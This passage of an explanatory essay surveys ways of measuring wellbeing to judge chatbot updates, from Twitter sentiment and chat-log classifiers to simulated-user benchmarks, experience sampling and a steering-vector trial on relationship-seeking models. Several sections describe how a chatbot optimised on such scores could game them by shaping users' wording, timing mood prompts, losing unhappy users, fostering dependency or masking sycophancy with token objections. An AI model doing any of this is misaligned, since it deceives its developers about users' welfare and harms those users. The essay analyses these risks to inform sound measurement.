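A later preprint, *An Important Digital Commons*, concludes that reweighted Twitter language provided the most valid indicators of American wellbeing available. Its estimates, from 1.53 billion posts by 5.25 million users, correlated at 0.70 with Gallup's across the same number of counties and predicted health and economic indicators better than Gallup's did. So did estimates from a separate model trained on 9,419 Twitter users without any Gallup data.

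The result is impressive but doesn't fully support that conclusion. Smoking rates might predict heart disease better than a question about life satisfaction does, but that wouldn't make them a better measure of wellbeing. If the text model picks up income, education and illness directly, it should predict economic and health statistics well regardless of how people feel. Sample size may also have helped, since the Twitter estimates drew on more than twice as many people per county as Gallup had responses.

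### Daily mood

These comparisons mostly test whether text can rank people or places, but feedback needs a score that changes when wellbeing changes. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, over 20 days in November 2020 at the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. They compared 268,128 answers to a mood question on its website with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in its discussion forum. The daily share of readers in a good mood correlated at 0.93 with the text score, which also explained 70% of the variation in day-to-day mood changes.

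In a preregistered replication by Pellert and colleagues, the sentiment of Austrian tweets correlated with the newspaper's mood survey at 0.63. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they shifted the tweets by a day and included some larger accounts, but they chose the shift after seeing the data. The basic finding is still the best evidence for using text scores as feedback, because it concerns changes in mood over time and doesn't depend on which places are rich.

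It comes from only 20 daily averages, however, during a wave of COVID-19 when the same news was affecting everyone. Mood measures detect large shared shocks most easily. A chatbot update would affect only the chatbot's users, probably slightly, and they wouldn't all discuss it in the same forum. Longer periods have also given strange results. In early work on Facebook that Kjell and colleagues describe, negative words rose and fell with life satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.72 across months.

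### Weak agreement between countries

The newest test is less encouraging. In *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026) extended the Human Flourishing Geographic Index beyond the United States and compared it with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. For each source, they estimated a latent factor (the common quantity that best accounts for how its indicators vary together). They then correlated the two factors.

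The indicators within the index were almost perfectly consistent with each other. Happiness correlated with their common factor at 0.99 and depression at −1.00, after rounding. But the correlation between the index's factor and the survey's was only 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.58. The correlation for religion was higher, at 0.58. For physical health, using the European Social Survey, the correlation was 0.50 with each country's results averaged over the years and 0.23 with the years kept separate.

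Iacus, Porro and Qi suggest that the wellbeing figure is low partly because the sources cover different things. The index includes depression, anxiety and inner peace, while the survey covers happiness, life satisfaction and control over one's life. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the index's five indicators are so nearly interchangeable that dropping depression and anxiety would hardly change its factor. The fitted model also implies that even the two measures of life satisfaction correlate at only about 0.23. The near-perfect agreement among the index's indicators may also be a warning sign. People can be satisfied and anxious at the same time, so such close agreement suggests that the model is mostly detecting whether a country's tweets sound cheerful.

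The result conflicts less with the American studies than it appears to. Because there are so few countries, the interval includes both zero and the pooled regional figure of 0.54. The highest American correlations also came from models trained on survey answers, whereas this index only classifies what posts express. Jaidka and colleagues' sentence-trained models, which did something similar, correlated with counties' life satisfaction at 0.24 and 0.29. The index also averages tweets without first averaging by person, so accounts that tweet more count for more.

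Countries are also harder to compare than counties because they differ in language, in who uses Twitter, and in how much people complain in public. Even within the United States, this last difference can reverse a result. Government survey data show more frequent mental distress in rural counties than in urban ones, but the index shows less expression of depression there. Iacus and colleagues attribute this to stigma and poorer internet access, and after they adjust for rurality and year, the index rises with surveyed distress. This explanation is plausible, though they didn't measure stigma. These differences mattered much less in Pellert and colleagues' study, which followed one community from day to day, so its habits of expression had little time to change.

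Together, the studies support using text to track large, short-term swings in a community's mood, and to estimate wellbeing in places similar to those whose survey data trained the model. They give much less reason to trust a text score on its own when populations write differently or when something changes how they write.

### Lost access and machine-written posts

Most of this evidence comes from Twitter, which researchers can no longer use in the same way because it ended academic access in July 2023. The American part of the Human Flourishing Geographic Index stops in June 2023. *An Important Digital Commons* argues for restoring access, but for now, outside researchers can't simply rerun these methods to see how a new chatbot affects public mood. The platforms still hold the posts and could do this themselves, but then the companies measuring the effect would have an interest in the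 result.

Models also go out of date. Kjell and colleagues expect them to need retraining about every decade as language changes, and they point to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches. In 2013 its figures were nearly double those of the health authorities, partly because it counted searches by people who were worried about bird flu but not ill.

Automated accounts are a growing problem. Estimates from before 2023 range from 8% to 18% of Twitter accounts. Averaging by person limits the influence of a bot that posts thousands of times, and Kjell and colleagues report that software can detect many bots. But someone who runs a thousand convincing accounts still counts as a thousand people. The Human Flourishing Geographic Index doesn't filter out bots because Iacus and colleagues judged detection methods too inconsistent over time and across languages.

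Removing every bot would still leave posts that real people publish but an AI system drafted. Part of the cheerfulness in these posts comes from the software, even when the person posting is miserable.

### How an AI system could raise the score

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggested replies change the sentiment of people's messages. Their software offered short replies like those in Gmail, where suggested replies made up 12% of messages in 2017. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy question, and each person was either given Google's suggestions or not. Those with suggestions sent more positive messages, mainly because the suggestions they used were positive. When the researchers excluded the suggested messages, the difference was no longer significant.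 Using more suggestions also made the other person's messages more positive, including those written without suggestions.

The second experiment's results, from 291 pairs, were more mixed. Negative suggestions made conversations about 0.35 standard deviations more negative than positive suggestions did, but conversations with Google's suggestions weren't significantly more positive than those with no suggestions. So the tone of the software's suggestions can affect the tone of a conversation, but it's less certain that this product made people sound happier. Neither experiment measured how the participants felt.

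An AI system can also influence what people write by choosing what they read. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in 2012, the News Feed algorithm left out some of friends' positive posts for one group and some of friends' negative posts for another. Seeing fewer positive posts lowered the share of positive words people wrote by 0.1 percentage points and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts had the reverse effect, lowering the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raising the share of positive words by 0.06 points.

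Facebook ran the experiment without asking these users for specific consent. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, later published an expression of concern about this.

The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 SD. Kramer and colleagues interpret them as emotions spreading from person to person, but they measured only words, using an earlier version of LIWC. The users may have felt different, or they may just have matched the tone around them. Even a change in expression this small could decide which chatbot version a company chooses if it optimises a text score. If people's answers on a 0–10 scale have an SD of about 2, then 0.02 SD is 0.04 points, which is the typical difference between versions in the earlier example.

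Both experiments show how a system can change what people express, which is one of the five ways to raise a score without improving wellbeing. Scoring errors are just as easy to exploit. If posts are scored with a word list, a writing assistant can raise the score by adding "love" and "lol". A model trained on surveys is harder to exploit this way, but its scores partly reflect differences in how well-off, educated people write. An assistant that polishes everyone's prose could therefore unintentionally make a poor county look more satisfied.

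The average can also rise because unhappy people stop posting. If two of the three people who wrote the unhappy tweets in the example of ten confide in a private chatbot instead, the score rises from 0.3 to about 0.63, whether or not the chatbot helps them.

Response shift is harder to detect in posts than in a survey, because people who post don't state the standard they use to judge their wellbeing. If a chatbot encourages people to list what they are grateful for, their posts could look the same whether they feel better or have only picked up the habit.

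The score also leaves out some harms. Suppose a social network trained its feed to make users' posts more cheerful. It could do this by hiding a post by someone whose mother had just died. Their friends might write slightly happier posts that week, which would raise the score, but the grieving person would get fewer messages when they needed them.

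## Classifiers that read conversations with AI systems

Most people who post in public don't use a given company's chatbot, so their posts are an indirect way to judge an update to it. The company's chat logs are more direct, because they contain only its users' conversations and the company can sort them by chatbot version. Few users would want employees to read their conversations, though, so companies have a language model read them.

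### How a company scores its own logs

Someone writes a fixed question, such as whether the user sounds lonely. A language model answers it for every conversation in a sample, usually by choosing from a short list of options. Software adds up the answers, and staff see only the totals, for example that 3% of last week's conversations got a "yes".

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a tool for this called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. It also handles open questions, such as what a conversation is about. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a model writes a short answer for each conversation, software groups similar answers, and the model then describes each group. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, which makes it harder to recognise anyone in the results. Even Anthropic's researchers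 don't see the underlying conversations.

### Emotional cues on ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a model to classify over 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's voice mode. They wrote 25 questions for the model to answer with yes, no or unsure. Five broad questions cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 cover specific cues, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". The model answers a specific question only if it answered yes to a related broad one, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion.

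The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of individual conversations. Better evidence comes from about 400 users who also answered a survey. Users who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend used affectionate language in 15.0% of their conversations, compared with 26.6% for those who strongly agreed. ChatGPT used pet names in 0.8% of the first group's conversations and 11.2% of the second's. So the classifiers pick up something that people report about themselves. But the researchers asked these users how they felt about ChatGPT, not how satisfied they were with their lives.

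Most users almost never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that platform averages may therefore hide effects on these few users. Suppose an update raises the share of distressed conversations from 20% to 40%, but only among 1% of users. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall share rises by 0.2 percentage points.

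Comparing logs can also be misleading when users choose between the options being compared. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers gave a yes 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. Yet when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. People who want an emotional conversation seem to choose voice. A company would have the same problem comparing an old and a new version of its chatbot if it let users choose between them.

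### Sentiment from the start of a conversation to the end

Another approach compares how a user sounds at the beginning and end of a conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) selected, from about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, the 131,484 in which people wanted things like personal advice, counselling or companionship. Where the user had sent at least six messages, a small model rated the first three and the last three on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). Leaving out roleplay, users' messages became slightly more positive on average, although the most common result was no change.

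Anthropic tested its labels more thoroughly than OpenAI did. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and the model agreed with them on the type of conversation in 84.3% of cases and on whether Claude had pushed back in 89.8%. To check sentiment, Anthropic tested the model on public datasets, where its accuracy ranged from 92.4% on film reviews to 67.6% on tweets. The best system on the tweets scored 73.4%. None of these checks compared the ratings with how Claude's users said they felt.

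The model's instructions, printed in the appendix to the 2025 study, are to rate only the tone of a message and ignore its subject. They include "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a message to rate as positive. This is reasonable for measuring tone, but it would be alarming to measure wellbeing this way.

Anthropic acknowledges that it measured only language and can't claim lasting benefits. It still takes the results to suggest that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns, which slightly overstates the evidence. As Anthropic itself notes, people tend to open with their problem and discuss it more neutrally later, so tone might improve whatever the chatbot did. The analysis also leaves out anyone who gave up in frustration after four messages. And a harmful conversation can end cheerfully, for instance if the chatbot has just praised a bad business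 plan. Comparing the change in tone between two randomly assigned versions would address the first problem, because users of both versions would open in much the same way, but it wouldn't address the other two.

### Positive words without a better mood

A small trial measured both tone and mood. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to three ways of practising mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which teaches people to regulate their emotions. One group used a website, one used an ordinary chatbot with the same materials, and one used a chatbot that coached them through DBT exercises. Of the 45 students, 42 completed the 30-day trial. Students in all three groups reported their mood before and after practising by picking one of five emojis. For the two chatbot groups, software also scored the sentiment of the first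 and last message in each session. Both scales ran from 0 to 10.

| Average change within a session | DBT chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the student's messages | 4.28 | 1.59 | 0.02 |
| Mood the student reported | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The DBT chatbot improved the sentiment of messages more than the ordinary chatbot did, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the two chatbots had the same effect. The difference in their effects on mood was not significant, and the median student in every group reported no change in mood.

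Scoring errors explain little of this rise in the messages' positivity. Two people rated 68 of the messages without knowing which chatbot the student had used, and the software's scores matched their average about as closely as their ratings matched each other.

The structure of the sessions is a more likely explanation. The DBT chatbot asked about a situation, guided the student in applying a skill to it, and gave feedback. A student who followed these steps could easily begin with a complaint and end with a calm answer while feeling much the same. One of the skills is to describe experiences without judging them, so the students were partly practising calmer wording.

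The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit to mood, which rose slightly more with the DBT chatbot, and the five-emoji scale was coarse. But a company that had only the messages would have seen a gain of more than four points and might have concluded that its users felt far better, when the users themselves reported a gain of about 0.6.

### Errors that nobody can read

In spring 2026, Anthropic let a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, use its tool to study their own questions. Each group received totals from about 250,000 conversations and was free to publish results that Anthropic might not like.

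The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic reports that, in the lab's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Warm replies may cheer people up, but cheerful people may also draw warmer replies. Or the model rating the conversation may score both sides as positive because the exchange sounds friendly. The correlation alone doesn't establish which of these explanations is right, and they have very different implications for a company deciding whether to make its chatbot warmer.

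Anthropic also found that results depend on how researchers word their questions. A poorly worded question can result in misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's logs, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the logs. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording was faulty.

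Questions that force an answer are especially risky. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a model asked for each user's attitude to running might label someone who wants book recommendations as disliking it, on the grounds that they seem to prefer sitting still. Asking how satisfied each user is with life would invite the same kind of guess, because many conversations are about spreadsheets or recipes and reveal little about life satisfaction. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable".

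*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that the tool recovered the correct categories for 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy. That test was about topics. The paper did not validate judgements about users' emotional states, and Anthropic warns against citing the paper's accuracy figures for them.

### Testing the chatbot's behaviour with simulated users

Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by simulating the users and scoring only what the chatbot does. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and expert submissions. Of these, 460 describe behaviour a chatbot should show, such as encouraging friendships, and 349 describe behaviour it should avoid, such as excessive flattery.

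For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the chatbot to choose. A second model played the user for up to six turns, and a third judged whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work for them, only 16.3% of the time. These rates don't measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail.

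The judge matched the majority verdict of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, while guessing yes or no would have matched in about half. However, the review covered only 18 of the 809 metrics, and the experts often disagreed with each other. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of them gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric. When the judge scored 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.

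The scores may also be biased towards OpenAI's models. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten chatbots tested and came second overall on both kinds of metric, just behind another OpenAI model. Those two models may have scored well because they behave better, but a second judge from a different developer would help to rule out bias.

Even a perfect judge would only establish how the chatbot behaved. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that passing a metric on supporting users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous. In one case, a frustrated user demands a definite answer about a job offer that would mean moving house, and the chatbot replies "Turn down this offer." The benchmark counts this as a failure because the chatbot made the decision for the user. Experts may be right that such replies usually do harm, but some people may be better off with a blunt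 answer. Researchers would have to follow real users to find out how these replies affect them.

Despite this gap, the company can run the test before release, without exposing anyone to a bad version. Every version faces the same scenarios, so a change in who uses the product can't affect the comparison. People can also read the transcripts and dispute the verdicts, which they can't do with private logs. On one set of seven metrics about interfering with users' planning, all ten chatbots failed every conversation. A metric that every version always fails can't help a company choose between versions. The researchers found the result suspicious and want to audit the criteria and verdicts before blaming the models.

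### How these scores could rise without helping anyone

A score based on users' messages rewards a chatbot for getting people to write warmly. The Oxford correlation is what one would expect if warm replies drew out warm words, and the experiments with suggested replies showed that software can influence the tone of a conversation. In OpenAI and MIT's randomised trial, however, a more engaging voice made the chatbot's messages more emotional than a neutral voice did, without clearly changing the users' messages. The change in the chatbot's messages would still raise any score that includes them.

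The score can also improve because unhappy users quit early. Suppose that sentiment rises by 0.1 in each of 800 conversations and falls by 0.3 in each of another 200, for an average change of +0.02. If half of the people in the second group now quit before their sixth message, Anthropic's method would exclude those 100 conversations and the average would rise to about +0.056, making the chatbot appear nearly three times as helpful.

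If a company trains its chatbot to score well on a classifier, the chatbot can learn whatever the classifier happens to reward. A chatbot that says "it's your decision" after every firm recommendation might pass more tests of autonomy while steering users just as much. Companies already use findings from chat logs in training. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic used a classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement or praise. It checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and kept its position when challenged. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then used what it had learned to prepare training data for newer models, and the rate in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to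 Opus 4.7. That may well be a real improvement, but a model could also lower its rate by raising a token objection before agreeing, and readers couldn't tell which had happened from the totals alone.

Response shift is as hard to detect in chat logs as in public posts. Chat logs and simulated conversations also miss harm that builds up outside the conversation. ImpactBench tests whether a chatbot encourages isolation or undermines other relationships, so it can catch some of the behaviour that might lead to such harm. But its six-turn conversations can't show a user slowly losing touch with friends over a year, and that user may appear in the company's logs to be one of its happiest customers.

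## Experience sampling of people's feelings during the day

Experience sampling, which health researchers call ecological momentary assessment, prompts people at random moments while they are awake to rate how they feel right then. Software averages the ratings, first for each person and then across people. Because people report their own feelings, the software doesn't have to infer them, as a classifier that reads chat logs does.

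For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) collected 1.7 million such ratings from 33,391 employed American adults. The main question was "How do you feel right now?", and people answered on a continuous line from "Very bad" to "Very good".

### How the schedule changes the average

Random timing gives every waking moment the same chance of being counted. Here is an invented Tuesday for one user of the chatbot, with her feelings scored from 0 to 100:

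| Time | What she is doing | Hours | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00–9:00 | Getting up and commuting | 2 | 40 |
| 9:00–17:00 | Working | 8 | 50 |
| 17:00–20:00 | Having dinner with a friend | 3 | 70 |
| 20:00–21:00 | Talking to the chatbot | 1 | 80 |
| 21:00–23:00 | At home alone | 2 | 55 |

Her day averages 55 when weighted by hours, and random prompts over many such days would give an average close to that. Prompts sent only during working hours would give 50. Prompts at 10:00, 14:00 and 20:30 would give 60, and prompts shown during every chatbot session would give 80.

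*Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* (2013), which drew on interviews with 47,222 adults in seven countries, found that people's feelings tended to improve over the day in most of them. A company that moved its prompts asking users how they feel from lunchtime to the evening could therefore expect a higher score without changing its product.

### Reconstructing the previous day

Kahneman and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, introduced the day reconstruction method, which needs only one sitting instead of prompts that interrupt people during the day. *As cold as a fish?* explains that people first write a diary of the previous day, dividing it into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and noting when each began and ended and what they were doing. They then rate how they felt during each episode. They write the diary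 before rating their feelings so that they don't think only of the most memorable events. The method can also cover moments when people would not have answered a prompt.

The reports of the 909 employed women in Kahneman's study closely matched established results from experience sampling, but later comparisons have found less agreement between the methods. *Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 59 studies of how people feel at work and away from it. Negative feelings were 0.22 SD higher at work, while positive feelings didn't differ. The results were more favourable to work when people answered on the spot than when they reconstructed the day. Biskup and colleagues suggest that when people answer from memory, their general ideas about work, many of them negative, influence what they report. Most studies used only one of the two methods, so other differences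 between the studies may have contributed. But if the explanation is right, people asked in the morning about last night's chatbot session would partly report their opinion of chatbots.

Day reconstruction is also an imprecise measure of how someone usually feels. *Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) found that day reconstruction scores were less stable than people's general ratings of their own wellbeing, and agreed no better with ratings by people who knew them. Some of that instability reflects real changes in how people feel, since yesterday may have been an unusually bad day.

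### The $75,000 plateau

The response scale can mislead as badly as the schedule. In the best-known case, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents could only answer yes or no when asked whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment or worry during a lot of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. Killingsworth later found no such plateau in the responses to his prompts. Average feelings rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

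Someone who has answered yes to every question about good feelings can't report feeling any better. According to Killingsworth, two studies had found a plateau using yes/no questions, and in both, over 70% of responses from even the poorest people were at the maximum for positive feelings. Among richer people the share was well above 80%. On the continuous scale, 5.5% of responses were at the maximum.

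Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the prompt data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that the plateau was real, but only for roughly the least happy 15–20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, a doubling of income was associated with about 1.3 more points out of 100 for incomes below $100,000, and about 0.2 for incomes above that, which was not significantly different from zero. Among the happiest people, the slope became steeper above $100,000. The yes/no questions were in effect a measure of unhappiness, because they could separate unhappy people from everyone else but couldn't show degrees of happiness among the rest.

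Feelings may still level off at some higher income. Another paper called *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) estimated the threshold from the same data and found a plateau above about $200,000, but its model allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. *Connecting the dots* (Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe, 2026) used a model without jumps and found that feelings kept rising past $200,000. The best-fitting bend moved to $500,000, with only one income bracket above it. The disputed differences are small, since median happiness at $250,000 was only about five points higher than at $15,000.

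A low ceiling could also change which chatbot version a company ships. Suppose eight of ten users feel 70 out of 100, two feel 30, and anyone above 50 says yes when asked whether they feel good. One update lifts the eight happier users to 80, which raises the average from 62 to 70 but leaves the share of yes answers at 80%. Another lifts the two unhappy users to 55, which raises the average only to 67 but the share of yes answers to 100%. A company choosing the update with the higher score would ship the first if it used the continuous scale and the second if it used the yes/no question. It may have good reason to prefer the update that helps its unhappiest users, but it should make that choice deliberately when it picks a response format.

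### Which moments go missing

In most studies, people answer the majority of prompts. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* (2021) pooled 68 datasets and found an average response rate of 81.9%, a little above the 75% and 78% in two earlier reviews. But response rates can fall quickly during a study. *Use of Electronic Ecological Momentary Assessment Methodologies in Physical Activity, Sedentary Behavior* (2023), a review of research on young adults, cites one study in which the rate fell from 72% at the start to 38% in the final wave, and another in which it fell from 40% in the first week to 19% in the third.

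The response rate also depends on which prompts are counted. *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* (2025) covers a year-long study in which 179 people received both full surveys and single-question prompts. They answered about 64% of the scheduled full surveys, but 71% of those that arrived. For single questions, the figures were 63% and 80%. When prompts didn't arrive, it was often because a device was off or in do-not-disturb mode.

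More importantly, people may feel different at the moments they miss. *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion* (2025) reports that, in the same research project, a full survey disappeared ten minutes after the first prompt. Someone who was driving or arguing throughout that time would leave no record of how they felt.

Some of the evidence on missed prompts is reassuring. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* (2026) followed people starting psychotherapy in Germany for a week and found that earlier suicidal thoughts or feelings of being trapped didn't predict missed prompts. In *Feasibility and acceptability of 7-day smartphone-based, activity-triggered Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2026), low-income older adults were about equally likely to miss a prompt at any time of day, on any day of the week, and whether or not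 they were walking. But neither study could observe how people felt when they missed a prompt. If a patient reported feeling calm at noon and at four but missed the two o'clock prompt because of a row with her sister, the data wouldn't show that she had been upset.

The resulting error equals the share of missed moments multiplied by how much worse people feel during them. If people miss 18% of prompts and feel 10 points worse at those times, the average is 1.8 points too high. When a company compares two randomly assigned versions, this error cancels out as long as users of both miss the same kinds of moments. It won't cancel if one version keeps people on their phones more, because those people will see more of the prompts.

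### Whether asking changes how people feel

*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) distinguishes two ways repeated questions could alter the results. They could change people's feelings, for example by making people more aware of their moods, or they could change only how people report their feelings. A bored participant, for instance, might start tapping the middle of the scale.

Short studies have mostly found little drift in the feelings people report. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* (2019), people reported positive, negative or neutral states for seven days, and none of the three showed a systematic rise or fall. An earlier study had found changes in happiness that depended on how prone people were to negative feelings. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* (2023)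 also found no drift in good or bad feelings in research on suicidal thoughts. Emotional clarity, or how well people understand their feelings, does seem to change, since it rose over time in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* (2024) regardless of how often people were prompted.

Very few studies have examined whether such effects build up, and a company might prompt the same users for years. Random assignment helps here too, if both groups get the same prompts.

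### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest real test of an update like the company's. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but the researchers varied its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, professed emotions, talked about itself and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

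The trial used five strengths of the vector, from −1 to +1. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a strength, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups. These are the average differences between people whose model had a positive strength and people whose model had a negative one, in points out of 100 unless marked:

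| Measure | When people answered | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, adjusted for mood just before | Just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| How engaging the model was | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| How helpful the model was | After each conversation | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Each week | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | End of the month | +5.8 |
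| Emotional health | End of the month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | End of the month | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the colder models in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, because people tired of them while warming to the colder models.

The benefit to mood also faded. Only people assigned to emotional topics rated their mood, immediately before and after each conversation. Their mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points with each session for relationship-seeking models and by 0.04 for colder models, the latter not significantly different from zero. At those rates, the advantage of relationship-seeking models would have narrowed from about 3.3 points to about 1.8 over the month, so some of it probably remained at the end.

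The emotional health measure combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, adjusted for people's answers before the trial. The interval around zero makes an average effect larger than 0.05 SD in either direction unlikely over four weeks, but it doesn't rule out slower effects or a large effect on a few people.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people who debated policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. Compared with them, the policy group improved and the emotional group stayed about the same, so the gap may come more from a missed benefit than from direct harm. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

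### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues explain why people grew more attached to something they enjoyed less by distinguishing liking from wanting, as is common in addiction research. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can want something without liking it, as when smokers crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

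Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting by how sad they were each week that the conversations were over. They estimated whether liking and wanting were rising or falling for each person. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more and want it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency.

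For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed this dependency profile, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. The difference was larger when the topic also differed, with one extra case per 11 people among those who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, compared with those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

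The profile is far from a diagnosis because it depends only on the direction of two trends, so a slight loss of interest counts the same as a steep one. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, which probably inflates the 23% figure more than it inflates the difference between groups. The evidence for the one-in-23 estimate is modest (one-sided p = 0.025).

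A behavioural test gave mixed support. At the end of the month, people could leave at once or stay longer to say goodbye to the model. As many as 44% said goodbye, about twice the odds in the single-conversation trial. But the rate was not significantly higher for relationship-seeking models than for cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest model also said goodbye.

If a company had ranked these models by people's mood just after using them, it would have picked a relationship-seeking one. Its users would have felt better briefly, with no detectable improvement in emotional health, and more of them would have become attached to a product they were enjoying less. In the trial, a moderate relationship-seeking strength of +0.5 appeared to be the most appealing and to produce the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28. Developers commonly train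 models on ratings of single conversations, which are collected when relationship-seeking models look best.

### Who controls the prompts

All five routes to a higher score apply here, and timing makes the first one easy. If the chatbot decides when to ask, training it for a higher score could teach it to ask just after a pleasant session and not after a user has logged off angry. This can also happen unintentionally, since a team that adjusts its prompts to get more replies may end up asking people mostly when they are relaxed and already holding their phones.

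Missing answers can raise the score too. If the woman in the example ignores every prompt on her commute and half of those at work, her Tuesday average rises from 55 to 60. The average across people also rises if unhappy people stop responding altogether. Kirk and colleagues kept most of their participants, but paid them £12 an hour plus bonuses, which a company is unlikely to offer all of its users.

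Users who have grown fond of the chatbot may also be reluctant to tell it that they feel awful, and would probably answer a neutral app more frankly. Response shift is also possible, because a line labelled only "Very bad" and "Very good" leaves people to decide what the middle means, which may change over time.

Random prompts spread over the whole day, on a schedule that neither the chatbot nor the product team can change, would largely fix the timing problem. They would also capture some of what the chatbot displaces. If it replaced the woman's dinner with her friend, her average would lose those three hours at 70 and include any loneliness later that evening. Kirk and colleagues didn't collect ratings like these, so we can't tell from their trial which model would have scored higher on a whole-day average.

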